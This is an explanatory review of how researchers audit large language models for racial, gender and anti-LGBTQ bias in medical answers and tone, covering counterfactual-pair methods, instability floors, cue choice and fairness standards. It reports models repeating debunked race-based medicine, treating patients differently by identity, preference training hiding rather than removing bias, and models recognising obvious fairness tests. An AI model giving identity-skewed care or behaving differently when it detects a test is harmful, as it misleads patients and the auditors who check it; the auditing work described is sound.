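# Racial, gender and anti-LGBTQ bias in the medical answers and tone of large language models

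## What biased medical answers and biased tone are

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Patients ask these chatbots about symptoms, test results and drugs, and clinicians use them to help with triage (sorting patients by urgency), diagnosis, messages to patients and medical notes. A model's answers are biased when their content or tone differs by the patient's or user's race, gender, sexual orientation or gender identity in ways that the person's clinical needs do not justify.

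Researchers look for such differences with audits, which are planned tests of whether a model treats people differently according to their identity. Their findings conflict. Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* and called bias pervasive, but four of the studies reported no significant bias. Their search ended in January 2025, so the models in those studies are now old.

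### How developers make a chatbot

Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of text from websites, books, journals and sometimes medical records. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. To predict well, the model must learn grammar, facts and the associations in the text, such as which drug goes with which disease, or which patients doctors tend to describe as exaggerating. Nobody labels these associations as sound or unsound during training. Medical records preserve past inequalities in diagnosis and treatment, as Suenghataiphorn and colleagues point out, and a model trained on them can reproduce those inequalities.

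A model at this point can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores new answers roughly as those people would. They then adjust the chatbot over many rounds to produce answers with higher scores. This stage shapes the chatbot's manner as much as its content, including how warm it sounds, how cautious it is and how readily it corrects the user. The chatbot can therefore pick up the human judges' preferences about tone.

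Preference training can also hide a bias without removing it. Young and Matthews (2026) note in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that developers train chatbots to respond carefully when a prompt mentions race or sex. An explicit label such as "Black woman" may therefore lead to a guarded answer that a name alone would not.

Suenghataiphorn and colleagues separate bias that comes from the data from bias that comes from the model's design and training. The distinction is not always clear. They cite, as an example of model-related bias, a study in which Gemini recommended strong opioids more often than GPT-4 did. That difference between two products is bias in the sense used here only if it affects groups of patients unequally. None of the 38 studies directly assessed bias that arises once a system is in use.

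### Where chatbots meet health care

More than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern health care, and over 40 million people a day ask it a health care question, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026). That same month, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect medical records and data from wearable devices (Goldman, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*, 2026). In a poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 32% of American adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Larger shares of Black, Hispanic and uninsured adults were turning to AI for mental health advice, so some of the people whom bias might harm rely on these tools more than others do.

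Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that people use chatbots to make their own diagnoses and understand laboratory results, and that nearly all who use them for health find the information helpful. Often no clinician checks the answer before the person acts on it. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, describes a lawsuit in which a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly cost him his life. The case illustrates the harm a wrong answer could do, though as she describes it, it does not concern identity.

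Over 80% of respondents to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI in their work, double the share in 2023. Most of that use was for documentation and summaries. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that by November many physicians were also using AI to make clinical decisions. Even documentation can do harm, because a note stays in the record, and stigmatising language (wording that casts doubt on a patient or blames her) reaches every clinician who opens the file later.

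### Why identical treatment is the wrong standard

Giving everyone the same medical answer is not always fair, because identity sometimes affects which care is best. Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues at Stanford (2025) designed their test around this problem in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*. They wrote 38 prompts with specialists in LGBTQIA+ health, most of them in pairs with and without a mention of identity. They sorted the situations by whether identity is relevant to the best care and whether medicine has a history of bias on the point.

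| History of medical bias? | Should identity affect care? | A question from the set, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Do lesbian women need Pap smears? |
| Yes | Possibly | Is the usual estimate of kidney function accurate in a trans man? |
| Yes | Yes | What should a clinician offer a bisexual man 24 hours after condomless sex with a woman? |
| None noted | No | What might explain two days of runny nose and cough in a gay man? |

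A gay man's sexuality has no bearing on a two-day cough, so the list of likely causes should be the same as for any other man. A model that moves HIV-related illness up the list is responding to the word "gay" rather than to the symptoms. The ordinary guidelines for Pap smears, which test for early signs of cervical cancer, also apply to women who have sex with women. Some clinicians have wrongly assumed that these women do not catch human papillomavirus, the infection behind most cervical cancer, and a model could repeat that error.

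A trans man, a man whose recorded sex at birth was female, needs cervical cancer screening if he still has a cervix, but generally not if a surgeon has removed it. If he has a cervix and asks a chatbot which cancer screening he needs, a chatbot that treats him exactly like other men and gives him the standard list for men misses a cancer risk. A chatbot that assumes every trans man has a cervix may recommend screening he doesn't need. Clinicians avoid these mistakes by taking an anatomic inventory, a record of which organs a patient has. Chang and colleagues include failure to take this inventory among the biases they test for with preventive-care prompts.

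In many of these cases the identity word stands in for another fact, such as an organ, a drug or an exposure. The answer to the kidney question depends on whether the trans man takes testosterone, and many trans people take no hormones. Even if he does, the Stanford team notes that the evidence that testosterone changes muscle mass, which affects the estimate, is unclear. For the bisexual man, the relevant fact is whether he also has male partners, because the data on taking the antibiotic doxycycline after sex to prevent infection come only from gay and bisexual men and trans women. A good answer is based on the underlying fact if the prompt includes it, and otherwise includes a question about it.

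Lujan and DiCarlo (2024), in *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences*, argue that racial groups are not genetically discrete and that race is a social category that people apply to themselves. Rates of some diseases, such as stroke, do differ between racial groups, and an answer that said otherwise would be wrong. But a group average seldom determines what care a patient with a known history and test results should receive.

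In all these cases, the same clinical need should get the same answer. The trans man with a cervix should get the screening that a woman with a cervix gets, and the gay man with a cold should get what any man with a cold gets. Because identity sometimes changes the clinical need, a different answer can be fair and an identical one unfair. Not every bad answer is biased, either. The four models that Chang and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier, gave inappropriate answers about as often when the prompt mentioned no LGBTQIA+ identity. The Stanford grid has no group of prompts in which identity should affect care and there is no history of medical prejudice on the point, so it cannot show how models handle relevant identity when they have no such prejudice to copy.

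### Wrong facts, different decisions, different manner

Biased answers do harm in three ways, and a model can do one without the others. The first is stating something false about a group, such as that Black people have thicker skin. This can happen without a patient, for example when a student asks a question. The second is making different decisions about the same case, such as giving the stronger drug to only one of two people with the same fracture and the same pain. In triage, this error can take the form of undertriage, which means assigning a lower urgency level than the condition warrants.

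A chatbot can also give users the same medical content in different tones, so that one gets warmth and another gets suspicion or a lecture. One example is tone policing, in which a user complains of discrimination and the chatbot objects to the user's anger or wording instead of addressing the complaint.

Suenghataiphorn and colleagues use a similar scheme. Their "allocative harm", the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities, corresponds to different decisions. Their "representational harm" covers stereotypes and slights to a group's standing, and "performance disparities" covers everything else. The scheme has no separate category for manner, so differences in manner are easy to overlook.

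Patients notice a provider's tone. In KFF's *LGBT Adults’ Experiences with Discrimination and Health Care Disparities* (2024), a 23-year-old from Alabama described a doctor who was "condescending about health information that I am already well-educated on". *PROJECT RESPECT* (Stein and Berkman, 2024) surveyed 290 seriously ill LGBTQ+ patients and partners, and 23.1% of patients reported that providers made them feel judged and 20.7% that providers were rude. A provider's manner also has medical consequences. When KFF asked about bad experiences in care over the previous three years, 39% of LGBT adults, compared with 15% of others, said that such an experience had made them less likely to seek care.

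### The human disparities a model could learn

Pain treatment is the best-documented case. In one emergency department, doctors gave painkillers to 57% of Black patients with a broken limb and 74% of white patients, although the two groups reported similar pain. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites this finding and similar ones, including a study of nearly a million children with appendicitis. Newer evidence also shows a difference in the type of treatment. *“Morbus Mediterraneus” and its impact on medical care in Germany* cites a 2024 conference study from Johns Hopkins University in which Black surgical patients were 74% more likely than white patients to receive opioids alone, without the combination of drugs that controls pain better. An audit that only counted opioid prescriptions would make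 it look as if Black patients were treated more generously.

Hoffman and colleagues investigated the cause of the gap. They gave 222 white medical students and residents two vignettes (short written patient cases), one about a Black patient and one about a white patient, and asked them to rate each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommend a treatment. The participants also judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of them false. About half rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. About 40% of first-year students and 25% of residents accepted that Black people's skin is thicker, and 29% of first-years and 4% of residents accepted that their blood clots faster.

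Participants who held more of these beliefs rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's and chose less accurate treatment for the Black patient. Those who held few rated the Black patient's pain higher and showed no bias in treatment. Later accounts often shorten the result to "half of trainees hold false beliefs". This overstates it, because rating a statement "possibly true" counted as believing it, the average participant accepted little more than one of the 11 statements, and the effects on ratings and treatment were small.

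Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, gave the same material to Gemini Pro and GPT-4. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements and GPT-4 endorsed 9%, compared with 12% for the human trainees. Pain ratings did not differ by race overall, but for both models and humans, Black patients were less likely to get a high rating where false beliefs were more frequent. This makes it plausible that models of that generation inherited such bias from text, but it does not settle whether later models do. Young and Matthews raised the same worry in 2026 but detected no such disparity in their own audit.

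The evidence on how human clinicians treat women is less consistent. Young and Matthews cite an emergency-department study in which women were less likely than men with similar pain scores to receive an opioid (45% against 56%). The evidence on heart disease is harder to interpret. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department* cites registry data on delays for women with one major type of heart attack. For *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments*, Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2026) followed 64,404 adults with chest pain in Western Australia. Staff put 2.0% of men but 0.9% of women in the most urgent category, and the gap remained after the researchers matched men and women on age and other illnesses.

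The women's lower average urgency may reflect lower average risk rather than bias. Within 30 days, about 9% of the men had died or been diagnosed with a heart attack or unstable angina, against about 4% of the women. Among matched patients who had such an outcome, triage categories did not differ significantly by sex. That comparison doesn't rule out bias, because the matched group was much smaller and still leaned the same way, with 44 of 1,213 women and 28 of 1,213 men in the third or fourth category. The count also misses undiagnosed heart attacks unless the patient died. *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes*, a Dutch study of urgent primary care, found no such gap, with 60.4% of women and 57.0% of men rated highly urgent. It concluded that staff were treating women more cautiously than men, since the women had the lower risk. A model trained on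 records like these could learn a real difference in risk, an unjustified habit, or both.

Chang and colleagues report that 16% of LGBTQ people describe discrimination in health care and 18% avoid care because they fear mistreatment. Surveys that count care missed for any reason give higher figures. In SSRS's *KFF Survey of Health Status and Caregiving* of May 2026, 58% of LGBTQ+ adults had postponed or skipped needed care, compared with 38% of other adults. The survey presents these figures as a matter of cost and access, and they do not measure fear. KFF's earlier survey also found that most LGBT adults describe their usual encounters as good, and 81% said that providers explain things clearly at least most of the time. In bad encounters, the problem is often what staff pay attention to. In interviews for *Encounters in the Swedish health and welfare sector*, LGBTQ+ patients described staff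 who dwelt on their sexuality or identity and did not listen to why they had come.

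## How researchers test whether identity changes an answer

Most audits of language models use counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the identity cue. The cue is anything in the text that signals a person's group, such as a stated label, a name, a pronoun or a dialect. If a model recommends a strong painkiller for a white man and a weak one for a Black man with the same broken wrist, the injury can't explain the difference. Before chatbots existed, economists used this design on people by sending employers fictitious job applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

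One pair of questions that differ only in the person's identity proves little, because a chatbot may give two different answers to the same question. An audit therefore needs many pairs and a way to separate the effect of identity from random variation.

### The steps of an audit

Researchers begin by writing the vignettes. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes FairMedAgent, a test system that takes a model through a whole case. The model assigns an urgency level, orders tests, receives fixed results, decides on admission and intensive care, prescribes painkillers and documents the visit. Most of the 16 vignettes come in clear, intermediate and borderline versions. The borderline versions matter because a model has little room to treat people differently when the right decision is obvious. The team also listed in advance the combinations of identity and task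 in which a difference would be clinically defensible, so that nobody would count those differences as bias.

Researchers then insert the identity cue. FairMedAgent puts it in a single line with a fixed format and leaves the rest of the case unchanged. Every version of the line has the same number of words, because an earlier design could not separate the effect of a patient's limited English from the effect of a different sentence structure.

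The comparison patient needs an identity label too. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmless medical questions to five models, either with no introduction or with a line in which the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher. Any of the three lines made the answers about 45% longer. The study tested roles rather than races or genders, but an audit that compares "a Black patient" with an unlabeled patient could similarly mix the effect of race with the effect of having any label. Comparing "a Black patient" with "a white patient" avoids this.

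The researchers then send each version to the model and collect the answers. A model chooses each fragment of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most likely fragment. The researchers start a new conversation for each request so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues also advise sending the versions in random order and recording the times, since companies sometimes update a model without changing its name.

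After comparing the groups' scores, researchers correct for the number of comparisons. By the usual standard, a test gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference. If there are no real differences, an audit with 36 comparisons should produce about two false alarms, and it has an 84% chance of producing at least one if the comparisons are independent. The Holm correction makes it unlikely that any false alarm will be reported as a finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings.

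Results close to the 0.05 significance threshold remain fragile even after correction for multiple comparisons. In the 2026 pain audit by Young and Matthews, one Holm-adjusted p-value fell from 0.064 to 0.044 only because the random numbers used in the calculation changed. They noticed this and fixed the procedure before the final analysis.

Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing which comparisons to report after seeing the results. Preregistration, publicly filing the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, guards against this. Many audits lack it, including the one by Young and Matthews, who therefore call their analyses exploratory. Suenghataiphorn and colleagues rated several of the 38 studies in their review as having a moderate risk of selective reporting.

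### Counting decisions or rating text

The simplest way to score an answer is to ask for a decision that a computer can count, such as yes or no to intensive care, or an urgency level from 1 to 5. Counting takes little effort, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. But it ignores the explanation, warnings and tone, which patients who use chatbots also see.

Free-text answers have to be judged, so Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, asked people to rate the answers of Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. They also released EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 examples in seven sets. The questions are adversarial, meaning that they are intended to provoke biased answers. Some contain a prejudiced premise, some are well-meant questions about unequal care in the United States, and others concern tropical diseases. Two sets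 are based on Med-PaLM 2's earlier failures, and two consist of counterfactual pairs.

The raters looked for six kinds of bias:

- facts that are wrong for some groups
- answers that leave out some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- silence about the social causes of unequal health
- failure to challenge a prejudiced premise
- withholding information or resources from some groups

They judged single answers, compared two answers to the same question, and compared the answers to the two halves of a counterfactual pair.

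Med-PaLM 2's scores are now out of date, but a study of its answers still shows how much a result depends on the questions and the raters. Specialists in health equity found bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions and 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions. EquityMedQA is adversarial, so it is useful for finding ways a model can fail, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails its usual users. On one mixed set of questions, the equity specialists reported bias in 22.0% of ratings and physicians in 7.8%. Members of the public reported it more often than either group.

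The raters also missed errors. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists flagged it. Most raters did not object when the model recommended kidney formulas that adjust for race, which newer formulas have replaced. Raters typically spent about a minute on each item. A low rate of reported bias can therefore mean either that the answers were good or that raters overlooked the errors.

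For counterfactual pairs, raters first judged whether the two ideal answers should differ, since identity sometimes changes the care a person needs. When they thought the ideal answers should be the same, they reported more bias if the actual answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, the similarity of the actual answers had no clear relation to the bias they reported. Measuring how alike two answers are is therefore useful only for questions where identity should make no difference.

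Because human raters are slow, many researchers now use a second language model as the judge. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health recommendations, checked its judge against human coders on 200 responses. On whether a response advised against a treatment, the judge agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other (0.835 and 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that a model can apply a narrow label with a fairly clear answer, but it doesn't show that a model can recognise condescension, which people disagree about.

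High agreement between judges doesn't guarantee correct scores, because they can make the same mistake. In a study by Sadi and colleagues, two people scored whether answers were correct and agreed 92.5% of the time. A later check found that both had marked requests for clarification as wrong answers, although the rules put these in a separate category. The team had to relabel 247 replies.

### The flip rate and the instability floor

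When researchers count decisions, the most common measure is the flip rate, the share of counterfactual pairs in which the model's decision changes. Some of those decisions would have changed even if the identity had not. The instability floor is the share of repeated runs of an unchanged input in which the decision changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues worked out exactly how the two measures are related for a yes-or-no decision.

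Suppose that a model recommends an opioid with probability p0 for a patient with one identity and p1 for the same patient with another. The researcher asks once about each. The decisions differ if the model recommends the drug only for the first patient, which has probability p0(1 − p1), or only for the second, which has probability p1(1 − p0). So

flip rate = p0(1 − p1) + p1(1 − p0)

If the researcher asks twice about the same patient, both probabilities are p, and the formula gives the floor, 2p(1 − p). The average of the two patients' floors is p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1). Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves p0² − 2p0p1 + p1², which is the square of the difference between the probabilities. Therefore

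flip rate = average of the two floors + (p1 − p0)²

Identity adds only the square of the difference between two groups' recommendation rates to the flip rate, so a real difference can look tiny. Suppose a model recommends an opioid to 30% of patients with one identity and 40% of patients with the other. Repeated answers for the same identity would disagree by chance at rates of 0.42 and 0.48, giving an average floor of 0.45. Answers for different identities would disagree at a rate of 0.46, only 0.01 above that floor. Yet the model would recommend the drug to 100 more patients per 1,000 in the favoured group.

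| p0 | p1 | Floor at p0 | Floor at p1 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

In the top row, the model treats the two identities alike, yet its answer flips in 42% of pairs, so a high flip rate doesn't prove bias. In the bottom row, identity shifts the decision by 10 points, but the flip rate is 0.46, below the floor of 0.48 at p0. A researcher who measured only that floor might conclude that identity had no effect, so a flip rate at or below the floor doesn't prove fairness either. Researchers need to measure the floor under both identities, and even then the excess is so small that a modest sample will rarely detect it.

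A better test records which way each decision flips, to distinguish directional bias, which consistently favours one group, from changes that go both ways. In the example with 30% and 40%, an audit of 1,000 different vignettes, with one answer for each version, would produce about 460 flips. In about 280 of them only the favoured patient would get the opioid, and in about 180 only the other patient would. If identity made no difference, the flips should split roughly 230 to 230, and a split as uneven as 280 to 180 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 audits. This comparison is McNemar's test, a signed paired test that ignores pairs in which the decisions agree.

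The signed test still needs enough cases. With 100 vignettes the expected split is 28 to 18, and chance alone produces a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five. With only four flips, even a 4-to-0 split has a p-value of 0.125, above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The test can also miss bias in a model that favours Black patients in half the vignettes and white patients in the other half, because the flips cancel out. To find that pattern, researchers have to run both versions many times and estimate p0 and p1 for each vignette.

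### How often models disagree with themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of their 16 vignettes ten times without changes to measure how often decisions vary by chance. Their main agent used a model that the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared every pair of runs of the same vignette on six kinds of decision, and the decision differed in 8.7% of the 4,320 comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because people can misuse them. The team gave the model no criteria for advising caution, so some of that variation may come from the vague question.

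Most of the instability was in a few cases. The model gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of 16 vignettes and six decisions. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range, so a model's size isn't a reliable guide to its floor.

The same team's small pilot shows how easily an audit can go wrong without this measurement. It covered four vignettes with six decisions each, and collected one answer per decision. When the descriptor changed to a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, 6 of 24 decisions changed, but 5 of 24 also changed when the descriptor stayed the same. The comparison was itself flawed because the team had reworded one prompt for the reference patient along the way, and they claim no disparity from it.

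Bellibatlu and colleagues compared earlier clinical audits, including EQUITRIAGE, which swaps patients' gender in emergency triage. None of these audits reported a floor for each decision beside its flip rates. In a 2025 audit that varied 31 sociodemographic labels, Omar and colleagues did rerun 100 vignettes and found no significant difference between the runs. That check covers only overall rates, and a model can recommend a scan for 30 of 100 patients in every run while choosing partly different patients each time.

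One remedy is to remove the randomness by setting the temperature to 0. This cut the floor to zero for three of the four models that the team ran on their own computer, and from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth. A model that they reached through a company's servers still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons. Small differences in how shared servers carry out the arithmetic can change an answer even at temperature 0. Asking five times and taking the majority decision removed 39% of the main agent's floor, though with so few vignettes the true figure could be anywhere from 18% to 64%.

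Setting the temperature to 0 and taking a majority vote both change what the audit measures. At temperature 0, a model choosing between yes and no gives the likelier answer. If changing the patient's identity raises the probability of a yes from 30% to 40%, the audit finds no difference because the answer is no for both patients, but a rise from 49% to 51% changes the answer every time. Majority voting can widen or narrow a gap. With five votes, 30% and 40% become about 16% and 32%, while 5% and 15% become about 0.1% and 2.7%. An audit should therefore use the same settings as the product that patients or clinicians use. If that product answers once at an ordinary temperature, its users get the full randomness of the model's answers.

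### Different cues can give opposite results

Researchers usually signal identity with one kind of cue and treat the result as the effect of race or gender. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of cue matters. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, asking for advice on health, salaries and the law. A typical health prompt described two days of unexplained weight loss and asked whether to see a doctor, yes or no. The right answer to each prompt did not depend on the user's race or gender.

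The researchers signalled race in four ways. They added a note to the chatbot's memory that the user was a Black male, or that the user's name was Tyrone. In other prompts, they wrote the question in African American English or placed it after a conversation between a chatbot and a real Black or white user. They used all of these methods except dialect to signal gender.

How the answers changed depended more on the kind of cue than on the group it signalled. Researchers measured how each cue changed the answers from prompt to prompt, then compared these patterns on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The patterns for Black and white users matched at about 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled race, while different cues for the same race matched at only about 0.66. The pattern for dialect differed most from the others.

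The apparent direction of bias also changed with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured white users, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. Gender cues also gave opposite results in eight of the nine. A single cue gave a different direction from most cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Many of these differences are small, however, and even a slight difference is statistically clear with millions of prompts. Names and past conversations tended to give results close to equality. In the model with the largest dialect effects, average outcomes for the Black-associated dialect ranged from 8% lower to 8% higher than for standard English.

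One reason for the conflict is that models often miss the cue. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users in 99.3% of prompts with an explicit label, but in only 8.6% to 35.6% of prompts with a name, depending on the list of names. The figure was 9.7% for dialect and below 2% for past conversations. Another reason is that cues carry other information. A name may suggest social class, and a dialect changes the grammar and formality of the question. One of the small models never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect effects of the three, so it was apparently responding to the wording itself.

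Explicit labels are unmistakable, but they can hide a bias that a subtler cue would reveal, as Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ImplicitBBQ*. Finding no bias with labels does not rule out bias with names or dialect, and the reverse is also true. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each result separately, because averaging can hide effects in opposite directions.

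### The form of the question

The form of the question can also affect the result. In a 2026 test on charitable aid, Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the name on each application or patient case signalled race and gender. The models gave a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four candidates.

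The reversal did not appear, and none of the audit's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. The comparisons combined three fields, three forms of question, and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian against white, and women against men). Vohra and Ravikiran fixed the main test before collecting data and call the plan preregistered, though they name no public registry.

In the audit's lending results, applications with Black-associated names got ratings 0.045 points higher than those with white-associated names, with an uncertainty range of 0.016 to 0.074. Taken alone, this difference has a p-value of about 0.0025, which most researchers would call strong evidence. But after correcting for 36 comparisons, the smallest p-value generally has to be below about 0.0014 to count as significant. The difference in hiring was almost the same size and in the same direction.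 Black applicants may therefore have a small advantage in ratings, but the audit does not establish it.

A null result is informative only if the audit could have detected a difference. This audit could have detected a very small difference in triage ratings. Black and white patients' ratings differed by 0.003 points on the five-point scale, with an uncertainty range of −0.015 to +0.021. Triage rankings were much less precise, and the audit could reliably detect only a shift of 0.232 places or more. That is over three times the largest ranking penalty in the charity test, so the audit could have missed a penalty as large as the one found there.

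Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to see whether their method would detect them. It measured an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not distinguish disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. Few audits include such a check, and it makes this null result more credible than most.

The audit's design also affected its results. Candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least comparable to that of any group. One follow-up seemed to show a penalty of 0.32 points for Black names, but those names appeared on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the penalty shrank to 0.01 points.

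Models also often recognise an obvious test. When four candidates' applications differed only in name, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked to explain in their own words what the request was for, they described 89% of these comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. They also gave equal ranks when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so the ties may just be the right response to identical applications. Either way, a comparison that always ends in a tie can't show how a model ranks realistic candidates. For single applications, which resemble the usual medical vignette, the models almost never volunteered that the request was a test.

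The biggest limitation of this audit is that it relies on names, and Tonneau and colleagues found that models often fail to infer race from a name. The audit is good evidence that names alone have little effect on triage ratings in these five models, but that evidence does not extend to patients who state their race or write in a dialect.

### Three standards that can conflict

Even a perfect audit has to assume some definition of fairness. Three are common:

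- **Demographic parity** means that a model makes a decision equally often in every group, for example that it rates the same share of men and women as urgent.
- **Calibration** means that the model's risk estimates are accurate in every group. Among the women whom it gives a 9% risk of a heart attack, about 9% have one, and the same is true of the men.
- **Counterfactual invariance** means that the decision stays the same when only the identity cue changes. Counterfactual pairs test for this.

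These standards can conflict when the groups differ in risk. In the chest-pain study by Stewart and colleagues, the 30-day risks were about 9% for men and 4% for women. To be calibrated, a model given only that a patient has chest pain and whether the patient is a man or a woman must estimate 9% for men and 4% for women, which breaks invariance. If it gives everyone the same estimate, such as 6.5%, it is invariant but understates the men's risk and overstates the women's. If a hospital treats every risk above 5% as urgent, the calibrated model also breaks parity, because it puts all the men and none of the women in the urgent group.

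More clinical information reduces the conflict between calibration and invariance, because the model can rely on test results instead of sex, but it doesn't produce parity. If a blood test is abnormal in 20% of men and 10% of women, a model that ignores sex and marks every abnormal result as urgent will still mark men as urgent at twice the rate of women. To equalise the rates, it would have to treat men and women with the same result differently.

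Invariance is the right standard for most questions in this field, because identity should not affect the answer. It is the wrong standard when an identity word is the only hint of a clinical need, as with the trans man and cervical screening. It also can't detect care that is equally bad for everyone. A model that always recommends too little pain relief has a flip rate and an instability floor of zero. Calibration depends on recorded outcomes, so if doctors miss more heart attacks in women, a model that matches the records will underestimate women's risk and still appear calibrated.

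Swapping the descriptor in a vignette tests whether a model responds to that descriptor, as Bellibatlu and colleagues note. In real records, race and gender may also affect which tests a doctor ordered, how long the note is and whether the doctor believed the patient. An audit that holds these constant can't measure how a model responds to differences in them.

### Audits usually test older models

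New models come out faster than studies are completed. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, education, coding and science. They scored each model on an index of general ability and compared it with the best public model at the time of the test. The typical paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers don't give the test date, so the researchers often had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that gave the date and tested a model with a score on the index, the lag was smaller, at 3.52 points.

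Their sample covers evaluations in general, but the bias audits in this section have the same problem. Two of the three models that Tonneau and colleagues tested are small open ones, and four of the six in the instability study are small enough to run on a laptop. Even GPT-5.2, the most capable model in the cue study, is older than GPT-5.6 Terra, which Vohra and Ravikiran tested in the same year.

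A newer model may have learned fewer false claims about race, or it may only give more guarded answers, so an older model isn't necessarily more biased. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the evaluations, so their work can't show which findings would change with newer models. They estimated that the conclusions in 52.5% of the abstracts were about "AI" in general rather than the models in the study, which makes it easy for readers to lose track of what researchers tested.

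## Race in medical facts, invented patients and diagnosis

Race can distort a model's medical output even when there is no real patient. A student who asks how to estimate kidney function may get an outdated, race-adjusted formula, and a teacher who asks for practice cases may get 50 patients of the same race. Researchers have documented both errors well in older models. It is less clear whether race changes the diagnosis or urgency level a model gives a particular patient, and the newest results on urgency conflict.

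### Discarded formulas and false biology

The kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. Doctors use its level to estimate how much blood the kidneys filter each minute, a figure called the eGFR. A formula that many laboratories adopted after 2009 combined creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A white man could have an eGFR of 18 while a Black man of the same age with the same creatinine level had one of 20.9. In the United States, patients can build up waiting time for a kidney transplant if they are on dialysis or have an eGFR of 20 or below. The white man would have qualified, but the Black man would have had to wait until his kidneys got worse.

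The multiplier came from studies in which Black participants had better kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine level. Doctors usually attributed this to greater muscle mass, but the evidence for this was poor. The formula also applied a group average to everyone a clinic had recorded as Black. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race. The new formula slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients on average and overestimates it in others. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduces these errors.

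Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, tested whether chatbots still repeated debunked claims about race. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard nine questions, five times each, and two physicians read all the answers. Every model repeated such claims in some answers. When asked simply how to calculate eGFR, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended adjusting for race and justified it with the false claim that Black people have different muscle mass.

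The models gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when the question mentioned a Black man or woman. In one answer, GPT-4 put normal values for Black people 10–15% below those for white people. Comparing answers to each question with and without a mention of race would therefore expose the lung error but could miss the kidney error, which appeared in both versions.

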